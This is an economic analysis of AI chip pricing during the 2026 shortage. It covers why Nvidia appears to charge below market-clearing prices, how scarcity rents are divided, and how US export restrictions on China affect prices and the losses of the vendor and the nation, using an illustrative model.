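Long contracts are the best-documented reason that vendors charge less than the market-clearing price. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* reported in August that companies that build Nvidia servers had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases, but only on systems shipped from early 2027. Memory makers negotiate prices roughly 6 to 12 months ahead, according to IFP. Even a vendor that tried to charge the market-clearing price would often be charging a price set several months earlier, which is usually too low when demand is growing this fast. This delay would create part of the gap even if vendors weren't deliberately holding prices down.

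The other explanations rest on documented facts, but the motive is an inference.

A vendor may charge less than it could during a shortage because it expects to deal with the same customers for years. Amazon had planned to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs from 2026, then agreed to take another 2 million over Nvidia's 2027 and 2028 financial years. Primary Ignition notes that the two companies have worked together for 16 years. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments, so it needs customers like Amazon to keep ordering when chips are easier to get, which they might not do if they felt cheated during the shortage.

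Chip suppliers remember how their customers treated them. In June 2026, when buyers were short of memory chips, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, complained about buyers who had pushed prices down in the 2023 slump. He said the low prices had shut down a lot of investment, according to MacRumors' *Micron Suggests Apple Helped Cause Memory Price Crisis* (2026).

Nvidia's largest customers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also design their own chips. Because a new chip takes years to develop, a customer decides whether to start based on what it expects Nvidia to charge later. If Nvidia charged as much as it could in 2026, it might lose sales to those chips in 2029. Customers are less able to switch during the shortage, because their own chips need the same scarce memory and, in most cases, TSMC's wafers and packaging. The Business Times similarly noted that whether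 the price increases help Nvidia's competitors depends on how much memory they can get.

Nvidia doesn't seem to make customers wait longer because they design their own chips. In August, Nvidia (2026) said that Google Cloud and Microsoft were already running its new Vera Rubin systems, as were Oracle and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius. But it didn't say how many systems each had received.

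Nvidia's guarantees and revenue-sharing deals may also give it a reason to limit its prices, because it would bear some of the loss if high prices caused the customers it supports to fail.

Antitrust or political pressure is the explanation with the least evidence. Nvidia ships over 60% of the world's AI computing power and might worry that very high prices would attract regulators, but this is a guess. Congress has considered at least one measure on chip prices, a fair-pricing provision in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which did not pass. IFP links the provision to the worry that Chinese buyers might be offered lower prices than American ones. The provision would have discouraged Nvidia from giving Chinese customers a discount, but not from charging everyone more.

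### Steady margins and rising rents

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold. Nvidia's gross margin has hardly changed in two years, although its revenue has more than tripled.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 75.0% |
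| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

The first two rows come from NVIDIA, the next two from the May results of Nvidia (2026), the July row from its August results, and the last from Tom's Hardware. The table leaves out the spring of 2025, when Nvidia wrote off H20 chips it could no longer sell to China and its margin fell to 60.5%.

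A margin of 75% means that Nvidia pays about $25 to make what it sells for $100. Those costs came to roughly $29 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The margin is an average for the whole company, including its networking equipment and gaming chips, so the margin on any one accelerator may be quite different.

Nvidia's steady margin and a remark by its finance chief suggest that it sets prices by adding a markup to its costs. In November 2025 the finance chief, Colette Kress, said that costs were rising but that "we are working to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). A vendor that prices this way raises its prices when memory becomes more expensive, but has no particular reason to raise them when more customers are waiting.

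Over the same period, the value of the computing that the chips provide went up. Three trackers of rental prices give these figures for 2026:

| Chip | Tracker | Period | Hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data | January to August | From just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| H100 | Ornn | January to October | Up 35% |
| H200 | Ornn | January to October | Up 160% |
| B200 | Silicon Data | January to August | From just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
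| B200 | Ornn | January to October | Up 120% |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | October to late November | From $7.72 to $7.19 |

Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. The Silicon Data figures are from UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, the Ornn figures from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and the B300 rents from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

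The trackers disagree widely about how much rents rose. Silicon Data reports that B200 rents rose by less than a fifth, while Ornn reports that they more than doubled. Ornn's 160% increase for the H200 is hard to believe for the market as a whole. IFP put the median H200 rent at about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, so an increase that large would bring it to over $10, well above the rent for the much newer B300. Ornn probably measures a different part of the market and started from a lower price.

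Measured rents also depend on whether a tracker uses advertised or transaction prices. In mid-October, the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals from smaller cloud companies, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an advertised price from one month with a transaction price from another could therefore create or hide a change of more than 20%. Still, the trackers all show that rents rose through most of 2026.

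If Nvidia had raised its prices in line with rents, its margin would have risen unless its costs had risen just as fast. Nvidia did charge somewhat more. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reported that the American price of a server with eight B300s rose from around $500,000 in late 2025 to about $550,000 in April 2026. But most of the benefit of higher rents went to companies that already owned chips.

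### One chip, several prices

When customers buy privately, a vendor can charge each one something different, which economists call price discrimination. This works best when those who pay less can't easily resell to those who pay more. IFP collected three prices for the H200, from late 2025 and early 2026:

- **$17,000 to $19,000** for some buyers, according to industry sources.
- **About $27,000** for Chinese buyers.
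- **$30,000 to $34,000** on American online markets.

Very large customers can probably negotiate the lowest price. Hyperscalers buy in bulk, and some can fall back on their own chips. A small company that needs 16 GPUs has much less bargaining power, and an online price may also include a reseller's profit. The $27,000 that Chinese buyers paid was less than the online price but perhaps 50% more than a hyperscaler paid.

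These prices date from when Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of unsold H200s, so standard economics would predict a price cut. IFP thinks some American buyers might have wanted the chips at $27,000. Nvidia may have worried that cheap H200s would reduce what customers would pay for its newer Blackwell chips, or that its regular H200 customers would demand the same discount. Either worry would explain why it preferred to negotiate separately with Chinese buyers, who couldn't legally buy Blackwell chips anyway. IFP calculates that the difference between the Chinese and online prices came to between $3 billion and $7 billion over a stock of about 950,000 chips.

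### Who gets the scarcity rent?

The H200 prices also show roughly how vendor and buyer divide the scarcity rent. In the earlier example, an H200 renting for $4.00 an hour could be worth about $39,900 to a cloud company. If Nvidia made its average margin on H200s sold for $27,000, each cost it about $6,750 to make. The scarcity rent is then about $33,150, and at that price Nvidia gets about $20,250 of it and the cloud company about $12,900.

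| Price | Nvidia's part | Buyer's part |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $11,250 | $21,900 |
| $27,000 | $20,250 | $12,900 |
| $32,000 | $25,250 | $7,900 |

The buyer gets nearly two-thirds of the rent at a price of $18,000, but less than a quarter at $32,000. When the buyer is Chinese, the US government also takes 25% of the sale. If Nvidia bore the whole charge, it would keep $13,500 of its $20,250, not much more than it makes from its most favoured customers. These figures depend on a production cost inferred from Nvidia's average margin and on one set of assumptions about future rents.

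A chip's production cost includes suppliers' profits, so suppliers also receive part of the rent. Memory makers have increased their share the most in 2026. In August, Kress told investors that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions" for memory and that prices had risen more than the company expected, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'*. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover to 72% or 73% in the following financial year as price increases took effect.

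Suppose Nvidia sells something for $100 that costs $25 to make. If the memory maker charges $3.50 more and Nvidia keeps its price the same, Nvidia's margin falls from 75% to 71.5%, and $3.50 of its profit goes to the memory maker. If Nvidia then raises its price to $103.50, the customer pays for the increase and Nvidia's profit returns to $75, although its margin is only about 72.5%. Nvidia's forecast looks similar, with memory makers taking some of its profit for a few months and its customers paying after that.

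Server prices may rise by more than 15% partly because servers contain a lot of ordinary memory as well as accelerators. If Nvidia has raised its own prices by more than its costs have risen, it will earn more per chip, even with a lower percentage margin.

Memory makers behave more like the textbook seller, who raises prices in a shortage, than Nvidia does. They sell a fairly standard product to many industries, and in past slumps their customers pushed hard for lower prices. Nvidia has responded by ordering far ahead, and its commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

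**The foundry.** TSMC reserves capacity for steady customers, which suggests that it charges less than it could. In October it was reportedly considering raising packaging prices by 20%, a small increase compared with an offer to pay double for wafers. Nvidia's high margin depends partly on TSMC keeping its prices down. If TSMC charged as much as its customers would pay, much of Nvidia's share of the rent would go to TSMC.

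**Cloud companies and their customers.** Cloud companies have been capturing more of the scarcity rent by raising their rates. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that Nebius would raise its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Hourly customers pay such increases immediately. Customers who signed long contracts a year or two ago don't, and UDN points out that they now pay less than the market rate. An AI developer with an old contract therefore keeps part of the scarcity rent until the contract ends, when the cloud company can capture it.

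### How a restriction turns one price into two

A government that closes part of the market separates buyers much more sharply than a vendor's private negotiations do. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example, with 100 chips to sell each month, charges the market-clearing price of $40,000. One country accounts for a tenth of the demand, so 10 chips go there and 90 go elsewhere. The government then bans sales to that country, and smugglers bring in only two chips a month.

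The other 98 chips now have to be sold in the open market. If demand in both places falls steadily as the price rises, the open-market price drops from $40,000 to about $38,200, while the price in the restricted country, where supply has fallen from ten chips to two, rises to $56,000. The restricted country's price changes more because the eight diverted chips were four-fifths of its supply but are less than a tenth of the open market's.

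A restriction may not lower the vendor's price if that price was already below the market-clearing level. At $30,000, buyers in the open market alone would want 135 chips, so the vendor could sell all 98 without a discount and would have a shorter queue. The restriction might then show up first in rents or in the price of used chips.

The price gap between smuggled servers in China and the same servers in the United States has widened. In July 2025 Chinese dealers were advertising banned B200 chips on social media, and a rack of eight cost about 50% more than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. By April 2026 The Standard's sources blamed tighter US controls for much higher prices. They said supply had become scarcer after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March.

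The price increases then spread to smaller equipment. Thubron reported in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had gone from around 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. In November, a Washington Post reporter asking around in a Shenzhen electronics market got a quote of about $3 million for a B300 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

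| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Eight B200s | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | About $280,000–330,000, from the 50% premium | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | Eight B300s | About 4 million yuan | About $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | Eight B300s | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | The Standard |
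| Mid-2026 | Eight B300s | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | Eight B300s | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | Eight B300s | About 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | Freedom Bunker |

The Chinese price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold in about a year. The gap between Chinese and American prices depends on which American price is used. The last two rows give similar prices for China, but one implies that a server costs five or six times as much there as in America, and the other implies two and a half to four times. The higher American prices come from online listings, which large buyers don't pay. Trade statistics provide a rough check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that figures for Malaysia and Indonesia implied an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per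 server, including some cheaper servers without accelerators. This fits a normal price of around half a million dollars better than one near a million.

The gap isn't a pure measure of the restriction's effect, either. Chinese demand for computing grew quickly in 2026, which would have raised prices there anyway. Smuggled servers come without Nvidia's support, and their price has to cover the smuggler's costs and the risk of arrest. The asking prices come from a handful of dealers and may be higher than what customers pay. Nvidia gets none of the premium, since it received the ordinary price when somebody bought the server legally in another country.

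Judging by rents, the cost of computing until recently differed much less between China and the United States than server prices did. In April, renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. That is about $4.65 per chip per hour, slightly less than the older B200 rented for in the United States at about the same time. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which probably limited rents in China.

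The American rule of November 2026 restricted that option, and rents then moved in opposite directions in China and America. One Chinese reseller said that B300 rents had risen nearly 10% since the middle of the month, while Liquid Compute's American figure was about 7% lower in late November than in October. Freedom Bunker also reports that an unusual number of used B300 systems came up for sale outside China. A few weeks of data from one reseller and one tracker can't show that the rule caused these changes, but one would expect them when a restriction splits a market.

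Freedom Bunker calculates that, at late-November American rental prices, $3 million would rent an eight-chip B300 server around the clock for about six years. That may be longer than the chips remain useful. A Chinese company that pays $3 million for the server presumably can't rent enough computing power at close to the American price.

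## How does market size change what a restriction costs?

In November 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the Chinese market for the company's data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. That May, Nvidia had said that the H20 ban cost it $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter and that it expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*.

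These figures measure what Chinese buyers would have spent. Nvidia's profit falls by less if it can sell the same chips to someone else, or if it never pays to make them. The United States may lose even less, because American companies benefit from any chips they get that would otherwise have gone to China.

It helps to keep three measures apart:

- **Lost sales** are the revenue the vendor used to earn in the restricted market.
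- **The vendor's loss** is the fall in its total profit.
- **The national loss** is the fall in the combined gains of the vendor and the buyers in the restricting country. A buyer's gain is what a chip is worth to it minus what it pays.

The national loss leaves out the harm to restricted buyers, who are foreign, and any benefit to security.

### An illustrative market

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. Buyers want N × (60 − P) million chips a year in the open market and R × (60 − P) million in the restricted market. P is the price in thousands of dollars, and N and R set the size of each market. If N is 0.16 and R is 0.04, then at a price of $35,000 buyers want 4 million chips a year in the open market and 1 million in the restricted market. Demand in both markets falls to zero at $60,000.

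The model covers a single year and has one vendor, which can get at most K million chips. The chips are identical and cost $10,000 each to make. All the open-market buyers are in the restricting country. None of these assumptions is quite true of the real market, and relaxing some of them changes the answer a lot.

The model's scale is about right for Nvidia, though. Based on estimates in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia sold about 3.7 million data-centre chips in its 2026 financial year, and its Blackwell chips sold for $45,800 on average. China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, compared with a fifth of demand in the model. With a production cost of $10,000, the model's vendor earns a gross margin of 71% at a price of $35,000 and 78% at $45,000, close to Nvidia's margin of about 75%.

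### Case 1: the vendor has capacity to spare

Suppose the vendor can get 5 million chips or more. Its profit at price P is the margin on each chip times the number it sells, or (P − 10) × 0.2 × (60 − P). Profit is highest when P is halfway between 10 and 60, so the vendor charges $35,000. It sells 4 million chips in the open market and 1 million in the restricted one.

The government now closes the restricted market. The vendor's most profitable price for the remaining buyers is still $35,000, because that price doesn't depend on N, which changes only how many chips they want. The vendor loses $35 billion of sales but saves the $10 billion it would have spent making those chips, so its profit falls by $25 billion. Home buyers pay the same price for the same number of chips as before, so the national loss is also $25 billion.

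In this case, the loss depends on the size of the restricted market, not the open market. Doubling R doubles the loss from $25 billion to $50 billion. If N doubles, closing the restricted market still costs $25 billion, because the vendor could already make every chip the open market wanted at that price.

### Case 2: the vendor is sold out at the market-clearing price

Now suppose that the vendor can get only 3 million chips and charges the market-clearing price, which is $45,000 with both markets open. When the government closes the restricted market, the vendor has to lower its price until buyers at home take the 600,000 chips that used to go there.

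| | Both markets open | Restricted market closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $45,000 | $41,250 | −$3,750 |
| Chips sold in the open market | 2.4 million | 3 million | +0.6 million |
| Chips sold in the restricted market | 0.6 million | 0 | −0.6 million |
| Vendor's profit | $105 billion | $93.75 billion | −$11.25 billion |
| Home buyers' gain | $18 billion | $28.125 billion | +$10.125 billion |
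| Combined | $123 billion | $121.875 billion | −$1.125 billion |

Lost sales are $27 billion, or 600,000 chips at $45,000 each. The vendor loses less than half of that because it still sells every chip, but at a lower price. The national loss is only $1.125 billion because home buyers gain most of what the vendor loses. They save $9 billion on the 2.4 million chips they would have bought anyway, and gain a little over $1 billion from the extra 600,000 they now buy.

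One can also calculate the national loss from those 600,000 chips. Foreign buyers paid $45,000 for each. The domestic buyers who get them instead value them at between $41,250 and almost $45,000, or about $43,100 on average, so the country loses roughly $1,900 per chip.

*Export Controls* (Bonarriva, Koscielski and Wilson, 2009), a staff paper from the US International Trade Commission, gives more or less the textbook account of an export ban. The ban sends all the former exports to the home market and lowers the price there, so producers lose and home buyers gain. The economic literature generally finds a net loss for the country. A large exporter could do better with an export tax, because foreign buyers who can't easily go elsewhere would pay part of it, and a complete ban gives up that income.

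There is also evidence that companies redirect sales between markets when something limits their output. In *Venting Out*, Almunia, Antràs and colleagues (2021) studied Spanish manufacturers before and after the 2008 financial crisis. In standard trade models, each extra unit costs a company the same to make, so a slump in one market shouldn't affect its sales in another, as in Case 1. But if the company has a fixed amount of some input, such as machinery, losing customers in one market makes it cheaper to serve the other.

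A well-run company tends to sell more everywhere, which hides any shift in sales from one market to another. Almunia and his co-authors therefore used changes in the number of vehicles per person in each Spanish municipality to isolate falls in local demand. When weak demand cut a company's sales in Spain by 10%, its exports rose by about 13% to 16%. This shift explained about half of the growth in Spanish goods exports between 2009 and 2013. The percentages don't apply directly to chips, because Spanish factories in a slump aren't much like a sold-out chip vendor and their sales moved from the home market to exports rather than the reverse. But the study is good evidence that treating each market separately can badly overstate what a company loses.

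IFP used a similar distinction in October 2025, when the government was considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. In IFP's scenario, China would buy 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make in 2026. If Nvidia could make extra chips to replace them, the United States would acquire 4.0 times as much computing power as China that year. If it couldn't, American buyers would get fewer chips and the ratio would fall to 3.3. IFP counted chips, not prices, so its figures can't show how much of the cost falls on the vendor.

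### Case 3: the vendor is sold out and holds its price down

Nvidia appears to charge less than the market-clearing price, probably in part because it has long contracts and wants to keep its customers. Suppose the vendor again has 3 million chips but charges $35,000, and buyers want 5 million at that price. If the vendor divides its chips in proportion to demand, the open market gets 2.4 million and the restricted market gets 600,000.

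After the ban, buyers in the open market still demand 4 million chips at $35,000 each, so the vendor sells all 3 million of its chips there without a discount. The extra sales there replace the full $21 billion it lost in the restricted market, and its profit stays at $75 billion.

Home buyers receive 600,000 more chips, each worth more to them than they pay. If chips go to the most valuable uses first, the extra ones are worth about $43,100 each, and home buyers gain about $4.9 billion. If the vendor fills orders by lottery instead, the extra chips go to queued buyers who value them at $47,500 on average, and the gain is $7.5 billion. In both cases the country gains even without counting the security benefit. The usual finding that an export ban makes the country poorer assumes that foreign buyers pay at least as much as the chips are worth at home, which is not true when the vendor holds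 its price down.

A vendor charging more than $35,000 also loses nothing, up to a price of $41,250, at which the open market alone would buy all 3 million chips. A vendor that had been charging $43,000 would have to cut its price by $1,750 to sell them all, and would lose $5.25 billion. The loss therefore depends on how far the old price was above the price at which the open market would buy the vendor's whole output.

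These differences matter when someone quotes a figure for lost sales. The table applies the ratios from each case to Huang's $50 billion.

| | Lost sales in the model | Vendor's loss | National loss | Vendor's loss on $50 billion | National loss on $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | $35 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| Sold out, clearing price | $27 billion | $11.25 billion | $1.125 billion | $21 billion | $2 billion |
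| Sold out, price held at $35,000 | $21 billion | None | Gain of $4.9 billion | None | Gain of $12 billion |

The last two columns show that the same $50 billion can correspond to either a large national loss or a national gain. They aren't estimates for Nvidia, since the ratios come from invented numbers.

Nvidia has sometimes reasoned as if it could sell every chip it made. In the early years of the controls, Shilov's article *Nvidia* reported that Colette Kress expected no "immediate material impact" from further restrictions on data-centre GPUs because worldwide demand was so strong. However, the $8 billion that Nvidia expected to lose in 2025 was from the H20, which was hard to sell anywhere else.

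### A formula for the vendor's loss

When the vendor is sold out at the market-clearing price, its loss is the number of chips it sells times the fall in price. One can find both prices by setting demand equal to K:

Price with both markets open = 60 − K / (N + R)

Price with the restricted market closed = 60 − K / N

Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by K gives:

Vendor's loss = K² × R / (N × (N + R))

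With K at 3, this is 9 × 0.04 / (0.16 × 0.20), or $11.25 billion.

The formula holds up to K = 25N, which is 4 million chips in this example. Above that, selling everything in the open market would push the price below $35,000, and the vendor would earn more by leaving some capacity idle. The loss then rises more slowly, from $20 billion at 4 million chips to $25 billion at 5 million. Beyond 5 million, the vendor has spare capacity even with both markets open, so the loss stays at $25 billion.

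The national loss equals the vendor's loss times half of the restricted market's share of demand. In the example, that share is 20%, so the national loss is 10% of the vendor's loss. With China's former 26% share of Nvidia's revenue, it would be 13%.

The number 60 doesn't appear in the formula. If every buyer became willing to pay $20,000 more per chip, the prices before and after the ban would both rise by $20,000. The vendor's loss would stay the same, but lost sales would rise from $27 billion to $39 billion.

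### What a bigger market means

People who say a restriction matters less or more because the AI chip market has grown may mean different kinds of growth. All the rows below apply when the price clears the market.

| Change to the example | Total revenue before the ban | Lost sales | Vendor's loss | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $135 billion | $27 billion | $11.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
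| Open-market demand (N) doubles | $155 billion | $17.2 billion | $3.125 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Restricted-market demand (R) doubles | $142.5 billion | $47.5 billion | $18.75 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Capacity (K) rises from 3 to 4 million | $160 billion | $32 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| N and R double, K stays the same | $157.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
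| N, R and K all double | $270 billion | $54 billion | $22.5 billion | $2.25 billion |

A larger restricted market raises the cost of the restriction, while a larger open market lowers it for two reasons. First, without the restriction, open-market buyers would outbid restricted buyers for more of the chips, so the vendor has fewer to redirect. Second, each redirected chip lowers the price by less because more buyers are willing to pay just under the current price.

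Extra capacity also makes the ban more expensive. A vendor with more chips has to cut its price further to sell the ones the restricted market would have taken, because it has already served the keenest buyers in the open market. The lower price applies to every chip it sells, so K is squared in the formula because the price cut is larger and there are more chips to sell at the reduced price.

When demand doubles in both markets but capacity doesn't, lost sales rise even though the vendor's loss falls by half. Anyone who measured the vendor's loss by lost sales would wrongly conclude that it had grown.

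The vendor's revenue before the ban isn't a reliable guide to what the ban costs it either. Doubling open-market demand raises that revenue to $155 billion, and adding a million chips of capacity raises it to $160 billion, but the ban costs the vendor about $3 billion in the first case and $20 billion in the second.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $22.6 billion in the quarter to April 2024 to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Apart from the H20 write-off, its gross margin hardly changed, so most of the growth probably came from selling more computing power, which required much more capacity. Customers are still waiting for chips, so open-market demand must also have grown a great deal.

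The size of the restricted market is harder to judge, because a restriction lowers the sales used to measure it. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) shows that revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion in the 2026 financial year, while revenue from American customers nearly doubled to $149.6 billion. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, so the fall in revenue doesn't mean they wanted fewer chips. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, those orders would come to $54 billion, close to Huang's estimate for the whole market.

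The last row of the table is therefore probably closest to what has happened since 2024, although the three quantities can't have grown at exactly the same rate. If they had, the dollar cost of a restriction would have grown with the industry and stayed at about 11% of the vendor's profit.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Chinese buyers may be willing to pay more than American ones. Suppose the most a restricted buyer would pay is $80,000 instead of $60,000, and everything else in Case 2 stays the same. The price with both markets open is then $49,000, and the restricted market takes 1.24 million of the 3 million chips. Closing that market costs the vendor $23.25 billion and the country $4.8 billion. If the vendor can also set a different price in each market, it will charge restricted buyers $57,000 and home buyers $47,000. The ban then costs the vendor about $26.5 billion, and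 the national loss rises to nearly $12 billion because home buyers pay much less for the redirected chips than foreign buyers did.

If a restricted buyer would pay at most $50,000, the vendor's loss falls to $5.25 billion and the national loss to about $250 million.

The evidence on willingness to pay is mixed. The H200's price for Chinese buyers, about $27,000, was below American online prices but probably above what hyperscalers paid. Dealers in China have recently asked several times the American price for smuggled Blackwell servers. Scarcity explains part of that gap. In the basic model, a few smuggled chips would sell for almost $60,000 each in the restricted market, but that is less than one and a half times the open-market price of $41,250, so the model can't explain the whole gap. Either some Chinese buyers are willing to pay far more than the model allows, or the asking prices include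 a lot of compensation for risk.

When there is more than one vendor, a single company can lose much more than the industry as a whole, because the foundry might give a competitor the capacity that the restricted market used to take. Suppose a new American competitor in Case 2 gets enough capacity to make all 600,000 redirected chips. The original vendor sells only 2.4 million, at the new price of $41,250, and loses $30 billion. That is more than its lost sales, because it also earns less on every chip it still sells. The competitor makes $18.75 billion, so together they lose the same $11.25 billion as before. The national loss doesn't change if the competitor's chips are equally good.

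When vendors have spare capacity, competition reduces what they earn on each chip, so together they lose slightly less from a ban. If two equal vendors each chose how much to make, taking the other's output as given, the price would be about $26,700 instead of $35,000. A ban would cost them $22.2 billion combined, compared with $25 billion for a single vendor.

Competitors may also react. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, showed that a change in one market can alter a company's costs in a second market, and so change its competitors' behavior there. For example, if a vendor redirected 600,000 chips to its home market, a competitor with flexible output might make fewer of its own. The price would then fall by less, which would help the vendor at the expense of home buyers. Competitors seem unlikely to cut output, though, while every vendor is trying to get more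 capacity than it has.

Many open-market buyers are outside the United States, and their gains don't count towards the national total. IFP estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If American buyers get that share of the open-market gain, the national loss at the market-clearing price rises from $1.1 billion to about $3.7 billion, and the national gain when the vendor holds its price at $35,000 falls from $4.9 billion to about $3.7 billion.

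Nvidia's accounts don't establish American companies' share of the gain, because they sort revenue by the headquarters of the direct buyer, and many direct buyers build servers for someone else. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, including $60.1 billion from customers with headquarters in the United States, $27.0 billion from those in Taiwan and $7.9 billion from those in China and Hong Kong. American cloud companies own data centres abroad, so the share of chips located in the United States probably understates American companies' share of the gain.

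The model also assumes that any chip barred from the restricted market suits a buyer at home. Suppose the 600,000 chips in Case 2 are finished when the ban takes effect and nobody else wants them. The vendor has already paid to make them, so it loses the full $27 billion. Home supply doesn't increase, so the price stays at $45,000 and the national loss is also $27 billion.

If the chips haven't been made yet, the cost of a restriction depends on whether the factories can make something else. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that making H200s takes little away from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips because the two have distinct supply chains. IFP disagrees, partly because TSMC uses 85% to 90% of the same tools for the different generations of chips. If the vendor could use only half of the freed capacity for home buyers, it would make 300,000 fewer chips in total.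 Its loss would be about $15.6 billion instead of $11.25 billion, but the national loss would be almost ten times as large, at $10.8 billion. The country loses only about $1,900 when a chip goes to a home buyer instead of a foreign one, but when the chip isn't made at all, it loses the difference between what the chip would have been worth and what it would have cost to make, which is more than $30,000.

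The results could look different over several years, because a single-year model treats the vendor's design costs as already paid and its capacity as fixed. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), from a think tank that opposed the controls, argues that chip companies need large markets because they spend so much before they sell the first chip. After a ban, a sold-out vendor can still spread that spending over the same number of chips, but it has less profit to pay for the next design.

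A ban could also lead suppliers to build less. If capacity in Case 2 fell from 3 million chips to 2.8 million, the national loss would grow from $1.1 billion to $7.5 billion. There is little sign so far that suppliers are cutting back. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled between April and October 2026, and Nvidia's August forecast already assumed that it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China.

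## Can chips refused to one market be sold in another?

A vendor that loses a market can resell its finished chips only if somebody else wants that model. If it hasn't made the chips yet, it can use the wafers, memory and packaging for a different model. Nvidia faced both situations in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 it held H20s, which it had designed for China and which had almost no other buyers. At the end of 2025 it had a large stock of H200s, older chips that American companies could use but had mostly stopped ordering. In 2026 it made new H200s for China with materials that could have gone into more advanced chips.

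### A chip made for one market

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It expected these charges even though accelerators were scarce at the time, which might have led other customers to take the chips.

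Nvidia had slowed the H20 down to meet the American export limits. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell it elsewhere, because it had an estimated 14% of the computing throughput of a high-end chip from the same generation. A cloud company with room for 10,000 accelerators could fill it with H20s and get only about as much throughput as 1,400 of the better chips would provide.

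Chinese companies bought the H20, and paid a high price for its performance, because they couldn't legally buy anything better from Nvidia. Nobody who was free to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 would have paid anything close to that price for an H20. Eight H20s used to sell in China for around 1.2 million yuan, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Sounds Out TSMC for 2M China H200 Chip Orders* (2025). When Nvidia was later allowed to offer the H200 there, it asked about 1.5 million yuan for eight, although each was roughly six times as powerful as an H20.

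A company normally values unsold stock at what it cost to make, and must write that value down if it no longer expects to recover the money. Nvidia's charge also included contracts to buy parts for Chinese orders it could no longer fill. The charge therefore measures what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on H20s, not what it would have sold them for.

Nvidia (2025) ultimately recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress said the charge was lower than expected because the company had reused some materials. She also complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. Parts not yet built into an H20 may fit another product, so a vendor with some warning can probably save more than one that has to stop overnight.

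Kress said on the same call that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". But in the following quarter a customer outside China bought about $650 million worth, which let Nvidia reverse $180 million of the write-down (Nvidia, 2025). If Nvidia had written those chips down to zero, they cost $180 million to make and sold at a gross margin of about 72%, close to its usual margin. So Nvidia doesn't seem to have sold them at a clearance price. But the $180 million was only 4% of the charge.

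### Checking the $15 billion

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang said that the ban had made Nvidia give up $15 billion of sales. He didn't say over what period.

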